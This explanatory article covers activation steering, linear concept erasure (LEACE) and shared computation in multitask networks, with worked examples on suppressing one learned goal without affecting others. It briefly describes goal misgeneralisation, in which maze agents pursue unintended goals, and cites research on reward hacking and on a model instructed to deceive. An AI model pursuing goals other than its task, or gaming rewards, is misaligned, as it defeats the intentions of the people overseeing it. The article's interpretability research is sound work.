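# Suppressing one learned goal without strengthening others: linear edits to entangled representations

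## What it means to control a learned goal with a linear edit

Activation steering techniques change how a trained neural network behaves by altering the values it computes as it runs, without changing the weights set by training. In the simplest version, a researcher finds a direction in the network's internal space that is associated with a behaviour, then pushes the network's state along that direction or removes the state's component along it. Researchers have used such edits to change how often language models refuse requests or flatter their users, and to change where game-playing agents go. It is difficult to change only one goal, because a network that has learned several may use the same internal parts for more than one of them. An edit aimed at one goal can then weaken or strengthen another.

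### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers for one token can be seen as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

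A direction d is an arrow of length one in the same space as an activation h. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the products gives the projection of h on d, written dᵀh, which measures how far h extends along d. When two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), moving an activation along one doesn't change its projection on the other.

The idea that a direction might represent something meaningful comes from work on word vectors in 2013, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave the modern form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are.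 The strong version is false because, for instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't show that no others are.

Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. In an Othello-playing network, linear probes (linear classifiers or regressions that estimate a property from activations) distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. A researcher could similarly fail to find a goal by looking for it under the wrong description.

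"Linear" is also ambiguous. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three meanings: a simple probe can extract a concept from activations, moving activations along a direction changes the output, or activations are sums of concept directions. Editing requires the second, and evidence for the first or third does not establish it.

### Adding, removing and clamping

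A linear edit changes an activation h in one of three basic ways. Vector addition replaces h with h + αv, where v is a steering vector and α sets the strength and sign of the edit. Projection ablation replaces h with h − d(dᵀh), which removes the component along the unit vector d. Clamping replaces h with h + (c − dᵀh)d, which sets the coordinate along d to a chosen value c. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses two milder variants of clamping: a cap that acts only when the projection exceeds a threshold, and a floor that acts only when it falls below one.

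The edits differ most in how they treat inputs where the concept is barely present. Take two activations, one with a projection of 5 on d and one with a projection of 1:

| Edit | New activation | 5 becomes | 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding −3d | h − 3d | 2 | −2 |
| Projection ablation | h − d(dᵀh) | 0 | 0 |
| Clamping to 2 | h + (2 − dᵀh)d | 2 | 2 |
| Capping at 2 | h − max(0, dᵀh − 2)d | 2 | 1 |

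Addition moves every activation by the same amount, including those that needed no correction. Ablation adapts to the input, but it can only remove the component along d. A cap leaves activations below a threshold unchanged, which is useful when side effects matter, but it requires choosing the threshold. Ablation can also be made permanent by editing the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that when a weight matrix W writes into the activation, replacing W with W − ddᵀW has the same effect on what it writes as ablating d each time the network runs.

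Clamping is common with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researcher picks one dictionary entry and fixes its strength. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports experiments Anthropic first published in 2024, describes clamping entries found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Interesting effects usually required strengths outside the range seen on ordinary text, typically up to ten times the entry's observed maximum, positive or negative. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

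### Building a steering vector

Most steering vectors come from a difference in means. The researcher collects pairs of examples that share a prompt but differ in the behaviour of interest. In a common design both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour while the other ends with the opposite answer. The network processes all of them, and the researcher records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at one layer. For N pairs the steering vector is

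v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

Adding v should make the behaviour more likely and subtracting it less likely.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that among all fixed vectors v, this one minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative activation h⁻ + v and its positive partner h⁺. They also compare it with vectors computed in other ways, on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), accuracy reached 90% with the mean difference, 82% with a vector taken from a classifier, and 68% with one taken from the main axis of variation among the differences.

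In the theorem, "optimal" refers only to distances between activations, averaged over the examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing about individual inputs or other behaviours. It also treats every difference between the positive and negative examples as part of the target. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and got distinct directions that worked about equally well. So there may be no single direction for a behaviour, and two vectors with the same effect on the target could still have different side effects.

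### What counts as a goal

Here, a goal is a disposition to bring about some outcome across a range of situations. The evidence for it is behaviour, and the agent doesn't need to have an inner wish. For example, reaching the red object is one of an agent's goals if the agent reaches it from many starting points, around unfamiliar walls and past other objects.

A behaviour is narrower than a goal. It is something the network observably does, such as turning left or refusing a request. Several goals can produce the same behaviour, and one goal can produce opposite behaviours in different places. A task is what somebody sets by writing a reward function or a prompt, and a network may perform it perfectly while having learned a different goal. A trait, such as politeness, is a manner that runs through many behaviours without aiming at any outcome. These distinctions aren't sharp, especially in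 language models, where much of the evidence about steering concerns behaviours and traits. Reducing a trait by subtracting a vector is weaker evidence about goals than it may seem, because nobody has checked whether the model would reach the same outcome by other means.

The main reason to want such edits is that an agent can learn a goal that differs from its task. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent outside its training conditions but pursues the wrong goal. One maze agent, trained with the cheese always near the top right corner, heads for that corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. Pursuing either goal earned the reward during training, so the reward could not separate them.

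Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals form across more than 100 training pipelines. Their agents learned by trial and error to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained in two stages, with a different goal object in each stage in all but a few cases. Brown and Young then placed 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and counted how often the agent reached each object first across 100 runs per pair.

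The agents chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, although they had not been trained to make such choices. The researchers gave each object a single score per agent, as in chess ratings, and these scores predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training also survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. If the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and produced only a weak preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to favour red more, but it favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

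Brown and Young found that more training towards a new target does not reliably erase an old one, so a method that removes the old goal directly would be useful. They did not edit any activations, but their findings suggest that removing one goal could affect others, since "the goal" in these agents is a set of attachments to features that other goals share. The evidence comes from one type of network in toy mazes, with one random seed per agent and at most two stages of training, whereas frontier language models go through many more.

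### Selective control

An edit can suppress a goal by paralysing the agent, so useful control has to be selective. Let B₀ be the rate of the target behaviour and B₁ to Bₖ the rates of the protected behaviours. An edit is selective if it lowers B₀ by at least m and changes each other Bᵢ by no more than a tolerance εᵢ. The evaluator has to choose m, the tolerances and the protected behaviours before the test, and the protected behaviours should include general competence. A change in any behaviour other than the target, in either direction, is called a side effect or cross-effect.

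*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a related quantity on the activations themselves. If an edit changes h into x, collateral damage is the average of (fᵀ(x − h))², the squared change in projection, over the directions f of features other than the target. It can be computed without behavioural tests. But the average can be small even when one protected feature moves a lot, and a shift along a feature direction matters only if later layers respond to it. Selective control is stricter because it sets a separate limit for each protected behaviour and is measured by what the network does.

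### Four senses of entanglement

People who call two behaviours "entangled" can mean at least four different things, and each has a different remedy.

Feature directions may overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer that stores more features than that must use some directions that aren't orthogonal, which is called superposition. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, use the smallest case, three independent concepts in a plane. If the three directions are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, pushing an activation down by one unit along any of them raises its projection on each of the others by half a unit. In thousands of dimensions the forced overlap can be much milder, because even random directions are nearly orthogonal there. Related features can overlap more.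 Nguyen and colleagues point out that feature directions in language models often cluster, and a push towards a cluster disturbs many of them at once.

Two goals may also depend on a shared computation, called a shared primitive. For example, an agent might use the same navigation routine to reach keys it fetches and doors it opens. Even if the directions for "key" and "door" are orthogonal, an edit that damages this routine would impair both goals. Removing the overlap between the steering vector and other goals' directions will not help if the edit works by damaging the routine.

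Sometimes the problem comes from the examples used to build the vector. If every refusal in the positive set is long and apologetic and every compliant answer in the negative set is short and blunt, the difference in means will contain length and apology along with refusal. Gao and colleagues write any difference between two activations as a weighted sum of concept directions, v = Σ αᵢaᵢ, and show that when there are more concepts than dimensions, different sets of weights can give the same v, so we can't tell from the vector alone which concepts went into it. When the examples are the cause, the network may still represent the behaviours separately, and better-matched examples may be enough to fix the problem.

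The last sense involves a shared downstream decision. An agent can take only one action at a time, so making one option less attractive makes the agent more likely to choose the others. In Brown and Young's model of choice, an agent reaches object A with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b + 1), where a and b are the values of the two objects and the 1 stands for reaching neither. With a = 2 and b = 1, the agent goes to A 67% of the time and to B 24%. If an edit lowers a to 0 and leaves b unchanged, visits to A fall to 21% and visits to B rise to 58%. Yet in a maze that contains only B, the agent reaches it 73% of the time both before and after the edit. Whether suppressing A "strengthened" B depends on whether one measures the value of B or the agent's choices, and a test that always offers both objects cannot distinguish the two.

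### Why reading a property is not the same as controlling it

Researchers usually use probes to look for something to edit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and they urge care about what its presence shows. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation, when a feature has become linearly decodable, from representation use, when later computation relies on it. A probe tests only for formation, so it can detect information that no later layer uses. Editing that information won't affect the model's behavior.

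Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give an example from Llama-2-7B of a probe that decodes a feature well but doesn't control it. They fitted the probe to predict a person's birth year from the activation at the end of the person's name. They then clamped the activation, setting its coordinate along the probe's direction to the value it has for another person. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the second person's. With an ordinary least-squares probe, it did not move. The mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit, although this probe had fitted the birth years better than any alternative. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted them less well but cut the editing error to 7.1. A direction trained only on the effects of the edits, and not on decoding, reached 6.4.

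The reason lies in how regression assigns weight. For each principal axis of the activations, the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the axis and the property, σ² is the variance of the activations along the axis, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, an axis along which activations barely vary has a tiny denominator, and even an accidental covariance gets a huge weight. The probe ends up pointing mostly along quiet axes that the network ignores. The penalty puts a floor under the denominator.

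Testing the probe on fresh data does not always expose the problem. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the unpenalised probe did about ten times better than the penalised one on held-out data, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Their language-model result covers one model and one property, and even the best direction removed only about half of the error.

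Even when editing along a direction changes a model's behavior, only part of that direction may be responsible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the direction of a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Of the entries most aligned with the probe, only about 12% were also among those to which the model's True or False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of these shared entries flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing entries that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker, at 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked entries on half of the data and tested on the other half. The flips also did not make the model, which had been instructed to deceive, more honest, since nearly all of them went from True to False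 whether or not False was correct.

Emneby and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that an edit can push activations to values that never occur naturally and trigger pathways the network does not normally use. They guarded against this by copying coordinates from real inputs. Clamping a dictionary entry to ten times its maximum lacks this safeguard. If such a large edit changes behaviour, it shows that the direction can control that behaviour, but not that the network ordinarily uses the direction to produce it.

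## Two behaviours that share a direction: a worked example

A two-dimensional example is enough to show when an edit can lower one behaviour and leave others alone. Give each behaviour a score that depends on the activation h, such as the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that an agent goes to a particular object. The gradient of the score, written g, lists how fast the score rises as each entry of h increases. If we subtract a vector v from the activation, the score of behaviour j changes by about

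Δsⱼ ≈ −gⱼᵀv.

The formula is exact when the score is a linear function of h, and accurate for other scores if the edit is small. It also covers ablation and clamping, because they too subtract a vector, though its length depends on the input.

### Suppressing A and protecting B

Let behaviour A have the gradient g_A = (1, 0) and behaviour B the gradient g_B = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The shortest edit that lowers A by 1 subtracts g_A. This also lowers B by 0.8, since g_Bᵀg_A = 0.8. If g_B were (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the same edit would raise B by 0.8. So whether suppressing one goal this way weakens or strengthens another depends on the sign of the dot product of their gradients.

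Now go back to g_B = (0.8, 0.6) and try to keep B fixed. We can do this by using only the part of g_A that is orthogonal to g_B:

g_A − 0.8 g_B = (0.36, −0.48).

This vector has length 0.6, and its unit vector is (0.6, −0.8). Moving the activation along that direction doesn't change B, but each unit of movement changes A by only 0.6, so lowering A by 1 takes an edit of length 1/0.6, or about 1.67. For unit gradients separated by an angle θ, the required length is 1/sin θ. The edit has to be 15% longer than one that lets B change when θ is 60 degrees, and almost six times as long when θ is 10 degrees.

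The longer edit can also change a behaviour that the shorter one doesn't affect. Let a third behaviour, C, have the gradient (0, 1). Subtracting g_A has no effect on C. Subtracting v = (1, −1.33), which protects B, raises C by 1.33, more than the intended change in A. An evaluator who tested only A and B would consider this edit a complete success.

### When no selective edit exists

Every edit that lowers A by exactly 1 has the form v = (1, y), so only y is left to choose. B changes by −(0.8 + 0.6y) and C by −y. Keeping B fixed requires y = −1.33, while keeping C fixed requires y = 0, so no such edit can do both.

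| Edit v | Length | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1.12 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, −1.33) | 1.67 | −1 | 0 | +1.33 |

In general, a selective edit exists only if g_A lies outside the span of the protected behaviours' gradients g₁ to gₖ, which is the set of all vectors we can build by scaling and adding them. If g_A lies in the span, then g_A = Σ cᵢgᵢ for some numbers cᵢ, and the change in A is the same combination of the changes in the protected behaviours. When those are all zero, A can't change either. If g_A lies outside the span, let r be what remains of g_A after we remove its projection onto the span. Then v = m r/‖r‖² lowers A by m and leaves the protected scores unchanged. It is the shortest edit that does so, with length m/‖r‖.

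Allowing B and C to change slightly lets A fall only slightly. In the example, g_A = 1.25 g_B − 0.75 g_C, so the change in A is 1.25 times the change in B minus 0.75 times the change in C. If B and C may each move by at most 0.1, A can fall by at most 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.2. Lowering A by 1 requires a tolerance of 0.5 on both, and in the middle row of the table both move by that full amount.

Real activations have far more than two dimensions, which makes it much easier to protect other behaviours. If the gradients pointed in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, protecting 100 behaviours would lengthen the edit by only about 1%. Protecting 4,000 would make it around 6.5 times as long. But the behaviours people want to separate are usually related, and protecting a single gradient close to g_A can lengthen the edit more than protecting hundreds of random ones.

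A harder problem is that the condition involves gradients, which depend on everything the network computes after the edited layer. Researchers usually work with directions extracted from examples, and making two of those orthogonal doesn't ensure that gᵀv = 0. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on documents about fictitious characters who each had two behaviours. One character explained science in the manner of a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Steering the model towards one behaviour also brought out the other. The researchers then removed the second behaviour's extracted direction from the steering vector. At the most effective layers and steering strengths, the second behaviour still appeared in 60 to 80% of responses, depending on the character.

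### How much overlap superposition forces

Superposition puts a lower limit on the overlap between feature directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the relevant bounds. If a layer stores n features along unit vectors in d dimensions, with n greater than d, at least one pair must have an overlap of size

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

This gives 0.5 for three features in a plane, as in the earlier example, but only about 0.015 for 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions.

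Each overlap of 0.015 is small, but together they have a larger effect because there are so many. On average, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others sum to at least (n − d)/d, which is 9 here. Suppose the network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it. A push of one unit along a typical feature then changes the other 40,959 readings by amounts whose squares sum to about 9 or more, even if no single reading changes much.

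Networks can tolerate this because most features are absent on any given input and later layers are nonlinear. A common nonlinearity, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it discards small negative interference. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features, f₁ and f₂, stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). Both readings are correct when only one feature is present, but if both are present at equal strength, they cancel and both readings are zero.

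In the same arrangement, suppressing one feature can make another appear. Start with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, so h = 1. Subtracting 1 removes the first feature and leaves the second absent, as intended. Subtracting 2 gives h = −1, which the network reads as the second feature being fully present. This effect can't be predicted from the gradient at h = 1, because the slope of the second feature's reading is zero there.

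### Gradients that change

The worked example used fixed gradients, but the slope of a behaviour's probability depends on the starting activation. Suppose the scores of A and B are log-odds and subtracting g_A lowers B's score by 0.8. If B's probability was 50%, it falls to 31%, but if it was 99%, it falls only to about 98%. A test set on which the protected behaviour is nearly certain can therefore hide a large side effect.

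Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study this problem at the last step of a language model, where the softmax function turns an activation into probabilities for the next token. A common way to steer a model is to add a probe's weight vector β to the activation. Park and colleagues call this a "type mismatch", because β is a rule for measuring activations and not a direction for moving them. When they used a probe to steer Gemma-3-4B from verbs such as "maintain" towards "maintains", a significant share of the probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way.

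Their alternative, dual steering, takes many small steps Δh, each of which solves

Cov(γ | h) Δh = εβ,

where γ stands for the output vectors of the possible tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and ε is a small number. The covariance changes as the probabilities change, so the method recalculates the direction after every step. Park and colleagues prove that the resulting path changes the other content of the output as little as possible for a given change in the probe's reading. The proof assumes that the probe is accurate everywhere and that tokens divide neatly into pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral words. In their experiments, dual steering preserved other content better than plain addition even where the assumptions failed. However, they tested it only on the representations that directly produce the output probabilities, whereas researchers often steer at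 intermediate layers, where the path from activation to output is much longer.

Even when the starting gradient is right, the linear formula's error grows roughly with the square of the edit's length if the score curves. An edit 1.67 times as long, like the one that protected B, has about 2.8 times the error. So an edit that removes the overlap between two behaviours according to the linear formula can still produce a new side effect through curvature, particularly if their gradients were close together and the protected edit had to be long.

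### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

A fixed steering vector often works on one prompt and fails on a similar one. Gao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, the cylindrical representation hypothesis. For a given prompt, the cylinder's axis is the line from the current activation to the activation the model would have if its output fluently expressed the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts will not point exactly along the axis of any particular prompt, so it also pushes the activation sideways. They summarise this sideways movement with a plane perpendicular to the axis. A push into some sectors of the plane helps the concept appear, while a push into others delays or suppresses it.

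They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, it took more steering strength both to make the concept appear and to make the text incoherent. The sideways part therefore makes steering more potent and more destructive, so it isn't just noise.

According to the hypothesis, one can predict the size of the sideways push but not its effect on a particular prompt, because the favourable sectors depend on the mixture of concepts behind the axis, which can't be determined from the axis alone. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of prompts to see whether those with similar axes needed similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, practically zero.

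This is good evidence that the outcome can't be predicted from the axis and the steering vector alone, though it might still be predictable from other information, such as the gradient on the prompt. The experiments also measured only the target concept and the coherence of the text, not a list of protected behaviours. They therefore help explain why suppressing A is unreliable, but provide less evidence about what happens to B.

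### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts have no single right direction, even in principle. For example, when a language model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the direction from one day to the next is different for each day. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. The line is far from Tuesday and Wednesday, and an activation halfway along it doesn't resemble any day.

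Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the straight path with one that follows the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along each path. The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curved path, but along the straight path it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

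The researchers measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up their distance from the answers the model gives without any edit. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight path's total was on average 2.8 times the curved path's.

Another experiment is closer to selective control. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a long random walk through them, from which it learned the layout. Steering along a curved surface fitted to the activations changed the model's vertical position with little effect on its horizontal position, and vice versa. Straight-line steering again jumped between positions. It had the same problem in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path, the predicted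 frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car.

Both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the choice between them matters only when an edit stops partway, as when someone wants to weaken a goal without removing it. Fitting the curve required knowing the order of the days or the shape of the grid in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and nobody knows what shape, if any, such concepts would have.

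### Erasing a concept with LEACE

The edits so far try to change how strongly a behaviour occurs. Concept erasure instead aims to remove information about a concept from the activations so that later computation can't use it. The standard linear method is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess.

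The guarantee depends on the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a group of activations equals its score at the group's mean. If the activations with the concept and those without it have the same mean, every linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal means are necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. "Better" here means a lower convex loss, such as the logistic loss commonly used to train classifiers. A linear rule chosen in some other way might still get more cases right than a constant guess.

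Many edits equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a concept that is either present or absent, let δ be the difference between the two means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The LEACE formula then simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

LEACE moves each activation along δ, as projection ablation does, but the distance depends on Σ. Suppose δ = (1, 1) and the two coordinates of the activations are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. After centring, ordinary projection subtracts (0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂)δ, while LEACE subtracts (0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂)δ, giving less weight to the higher-variance coordinate. Both remove the difference in means, but the average squared change is 2.5 for projection and 1.6 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are the same when the activations have zero mean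 and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance.

The choice of eraser can greatly affect the result. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that removes the same linear information but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. Erasing a random subspace of the same size had no measurable effect. A researcher who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

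### What LEACE does not guarantee

LEACE minimises the overall change to the activations, but does not specifically protect a concept that is correlated with the erased one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, work out the consequences, using chest X-rays as one case. A network's representation of an X-ray should reveal whether the patient has a collapsed lung, but not whether they have a chest tube, which is a common treatment for it. In their data from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube.

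Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung separates sick from healthy patients by one unit, whether or not they have a tube. Before erasure, the average score of images with a tube is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77 higher than that of images without one, simply because more of those patients are sick. Linear erasure requires the two averages to be equal. If the separation between sick and healthy stays the same, the edit must shift every image with a tube down by 0.77:

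| Patient | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no tube | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| Sick, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| Sick, tube | 1 | 0.23 |

Sick patients with a tube now score close to healthy patients without one, so the diagnosis is less reliable. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score now differs between those with and without a tube, which it didn't before. He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when two yes-or-no properties are correlated. An edit that removes all linear information about one property, both overall and within each group defined by the other, also removes all linear signal of the other.

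Their results match the theorem. After LEACE, chest tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis. In a separate test on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the erased attribute remained detectable within groups in all four image networks they tried. They propose a variant that removes only the differences within each group. It recovers most of the lost diagnostic accuracy but, by design, leaves the overall correlation in place.

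The same thing may have happened in one of the original LEACE experiments. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap between how often the classifier correctly recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158. Goals that an agent usually pursues in the same situations would be correlated, as gender and profession are, so erasing one could damage the other and still leave traces of the first.

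Nonlinear traces can also survive. Suppose one coordinate is 0 when a concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present. The coordinate's mean is 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but its absolute value identifies the concept perfectly. A later layer with a ReLU can easily compute it. LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, and He and colleagues note that some linear information can remain in new data.

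Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove the traces of a concept that LEACE leaves behind. Their method trains a nonlinear classifier to detect the concept, moves each activation a short distance to reduce the signal, and regularly retrains the classifier to find remaining traces. Each step moves only in directions in which nearby natural activations vary, for much the same reason that Wurgaft and colleagues steer along a curve. Across 119 settings, including 13 language models, the version that began with LEACE and a correction for differences in covariance performed best of the methods tested, under the same limits on damage to other concepts.

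Even so, when one nonlinear classifier can't find a concept, another may still detect it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets a stricter standard: the edited activation must contain no information about the concept at all. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that meeting such a standard without damaging other content is computationally intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the original representation, but discarding dimensions may also remove other information stored in them.

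## A recurrent network that reuses the same parts across fifteen tasks

Keeping two behaviours' directions apart doesn't help if both behaviours depend on the same piece of computation. The clearest examples of such sharing come from small recurrent networks, which feed their own activation back into themselves at every time step. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained these networks on fifteen tasks commonly used to study humans and other animals, then worked out which parts of the computation the tasks shared. Their networks adapt a 2019 design that handled twenty such tasks.

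### Inputs, outputs and two of the tasks

At each step the network receives 20 numbers. One is a fixation signal, which in most tasks is 1 while the network must wait and 0 when it must respond. Four describe up to two stimuli, each with an angle θ and a strength A, encoded as A sin θ and A cos θ. The other 15 make up the task signal, in which the entry for the current task is 1 and the rest are 0 throughout the trial. The network outputs three numbers. One shows whether it is responding, and the other two give the direction of the response.

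Leaving out the noise, the activation h changes at each step according to

h_new = 0.8h + 0.2σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b),

where u is the input, W_rec and W_in are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned constant vector, and σ is usually the softplus function, a smooth curve whose values are always positive.

Two of the tasks, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, differ only in the task signal and the correct answer. Each trial begins with 300 to 700 milliseconds in which the network receives the task signal but no stimulus. A stimulus then appears, for example at 90 degrees, for 200 to 1,600 milliseconds. After it disappears, the network must wait another 200 to 1,600 milliseconds. When the fixation signal drops to 0, the network must respond at 90 degrees in MemoryPro and in the opposite direction, 270 degrees, in MemoryAnti. A response within 18 degrees of the target counts as correct, and an early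 response fails the trial.

### Fixed points and what they do

A fixed point is an activation that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant. If small displacements from it shrink in every direction, the point is an attractor, and nearby activations settle there. If displacements grow in some direction, the point is unstable, and nearby activations move away. Driscoll and colleagues searched for fixed points in each period of each task and found that certain arrangements, which they call dynamical motifs, recurred.

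The ring attractor is a circle of fixed points that stores an angle. An activation pushed off the ring returns to it, but one pushed along the ring stays at its new position, so the position preserves the angle after the stimulus has gone. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti share such a ring, and so do two tasks in which the network receives two stimuli in succession and must move towards the stronger one.

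While the network waits, the ring is orthogonal to the output weights, so the stored angle has no effect on the output. When the fixation signal drops, the ring rotates and is no longer orthogonal to those weights, so the output begins to reflect the stored angle. To check that the ring was the same before and after, Driscoll and colleagues gradually moved the input from its waiting value to its response value and found a ring at every intermediate setting. The network reuses this rotation in tasks with a delayed response.

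The network's decision boundaries involve unstable fixed points. In the task ReactCategoryPro, the network should respond if two successive angles lie in the same half of the circle, and in ReactCategoryAnti if they lie in opposite halves. In both tasks, the same unstable fixed point pushes the activation away from the boundary between the halves, and the same two attractors then store which half the first angle was in, but not its exact value.

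In a network trained only on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the task signal moves an unstable fixed point, so the same stimulus, while present, sends the activation to a different place in each task. Afterward, both tasks use the same ring, where position corresponds to the direction of the response. The network therefore stores a 90-degree stimulus as 90 degrees in MemoryPro and 270 degrees in MemoryAnti.

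Networks still shared motifs when Driscoll and colleagues made them nearly ten times as large and removed the noise. This suggests that the sharing is not caused by a lack of capacity, as it is in superposition. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that it arises because the tasks have subtasks in common, though the training method may contribute. If so, a bigger network would not necessarily be easier to edit selectively. However, three of the fifteen tasks, including the one that calls for an immediate response in the opposite direction, each had a period with a motif that was not shared.

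### Silencing groups of units

Shared fixed points suggest that tasks depend on the same parts of the network, and disabling those parts is a stronger test. Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period of each task, and grouped units with similar profiles. In a 128-unit network, they then set the output of one group or two neighbouring groups at a time to zero for whole trials.

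| What the silenced units supported | Example of a disrupted task | Example of a task largely spared |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | MemoryPro and MemoryAnti | Tasks without a delayed response |
| Reversing the stimulus direction | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Stimuli of the first type | Choosing the stronger stimulus of the first type | The same choice for the second type |
| Stimuli of the second type | Choosing the stronger stimulus of the second type | The same choice for the first type |
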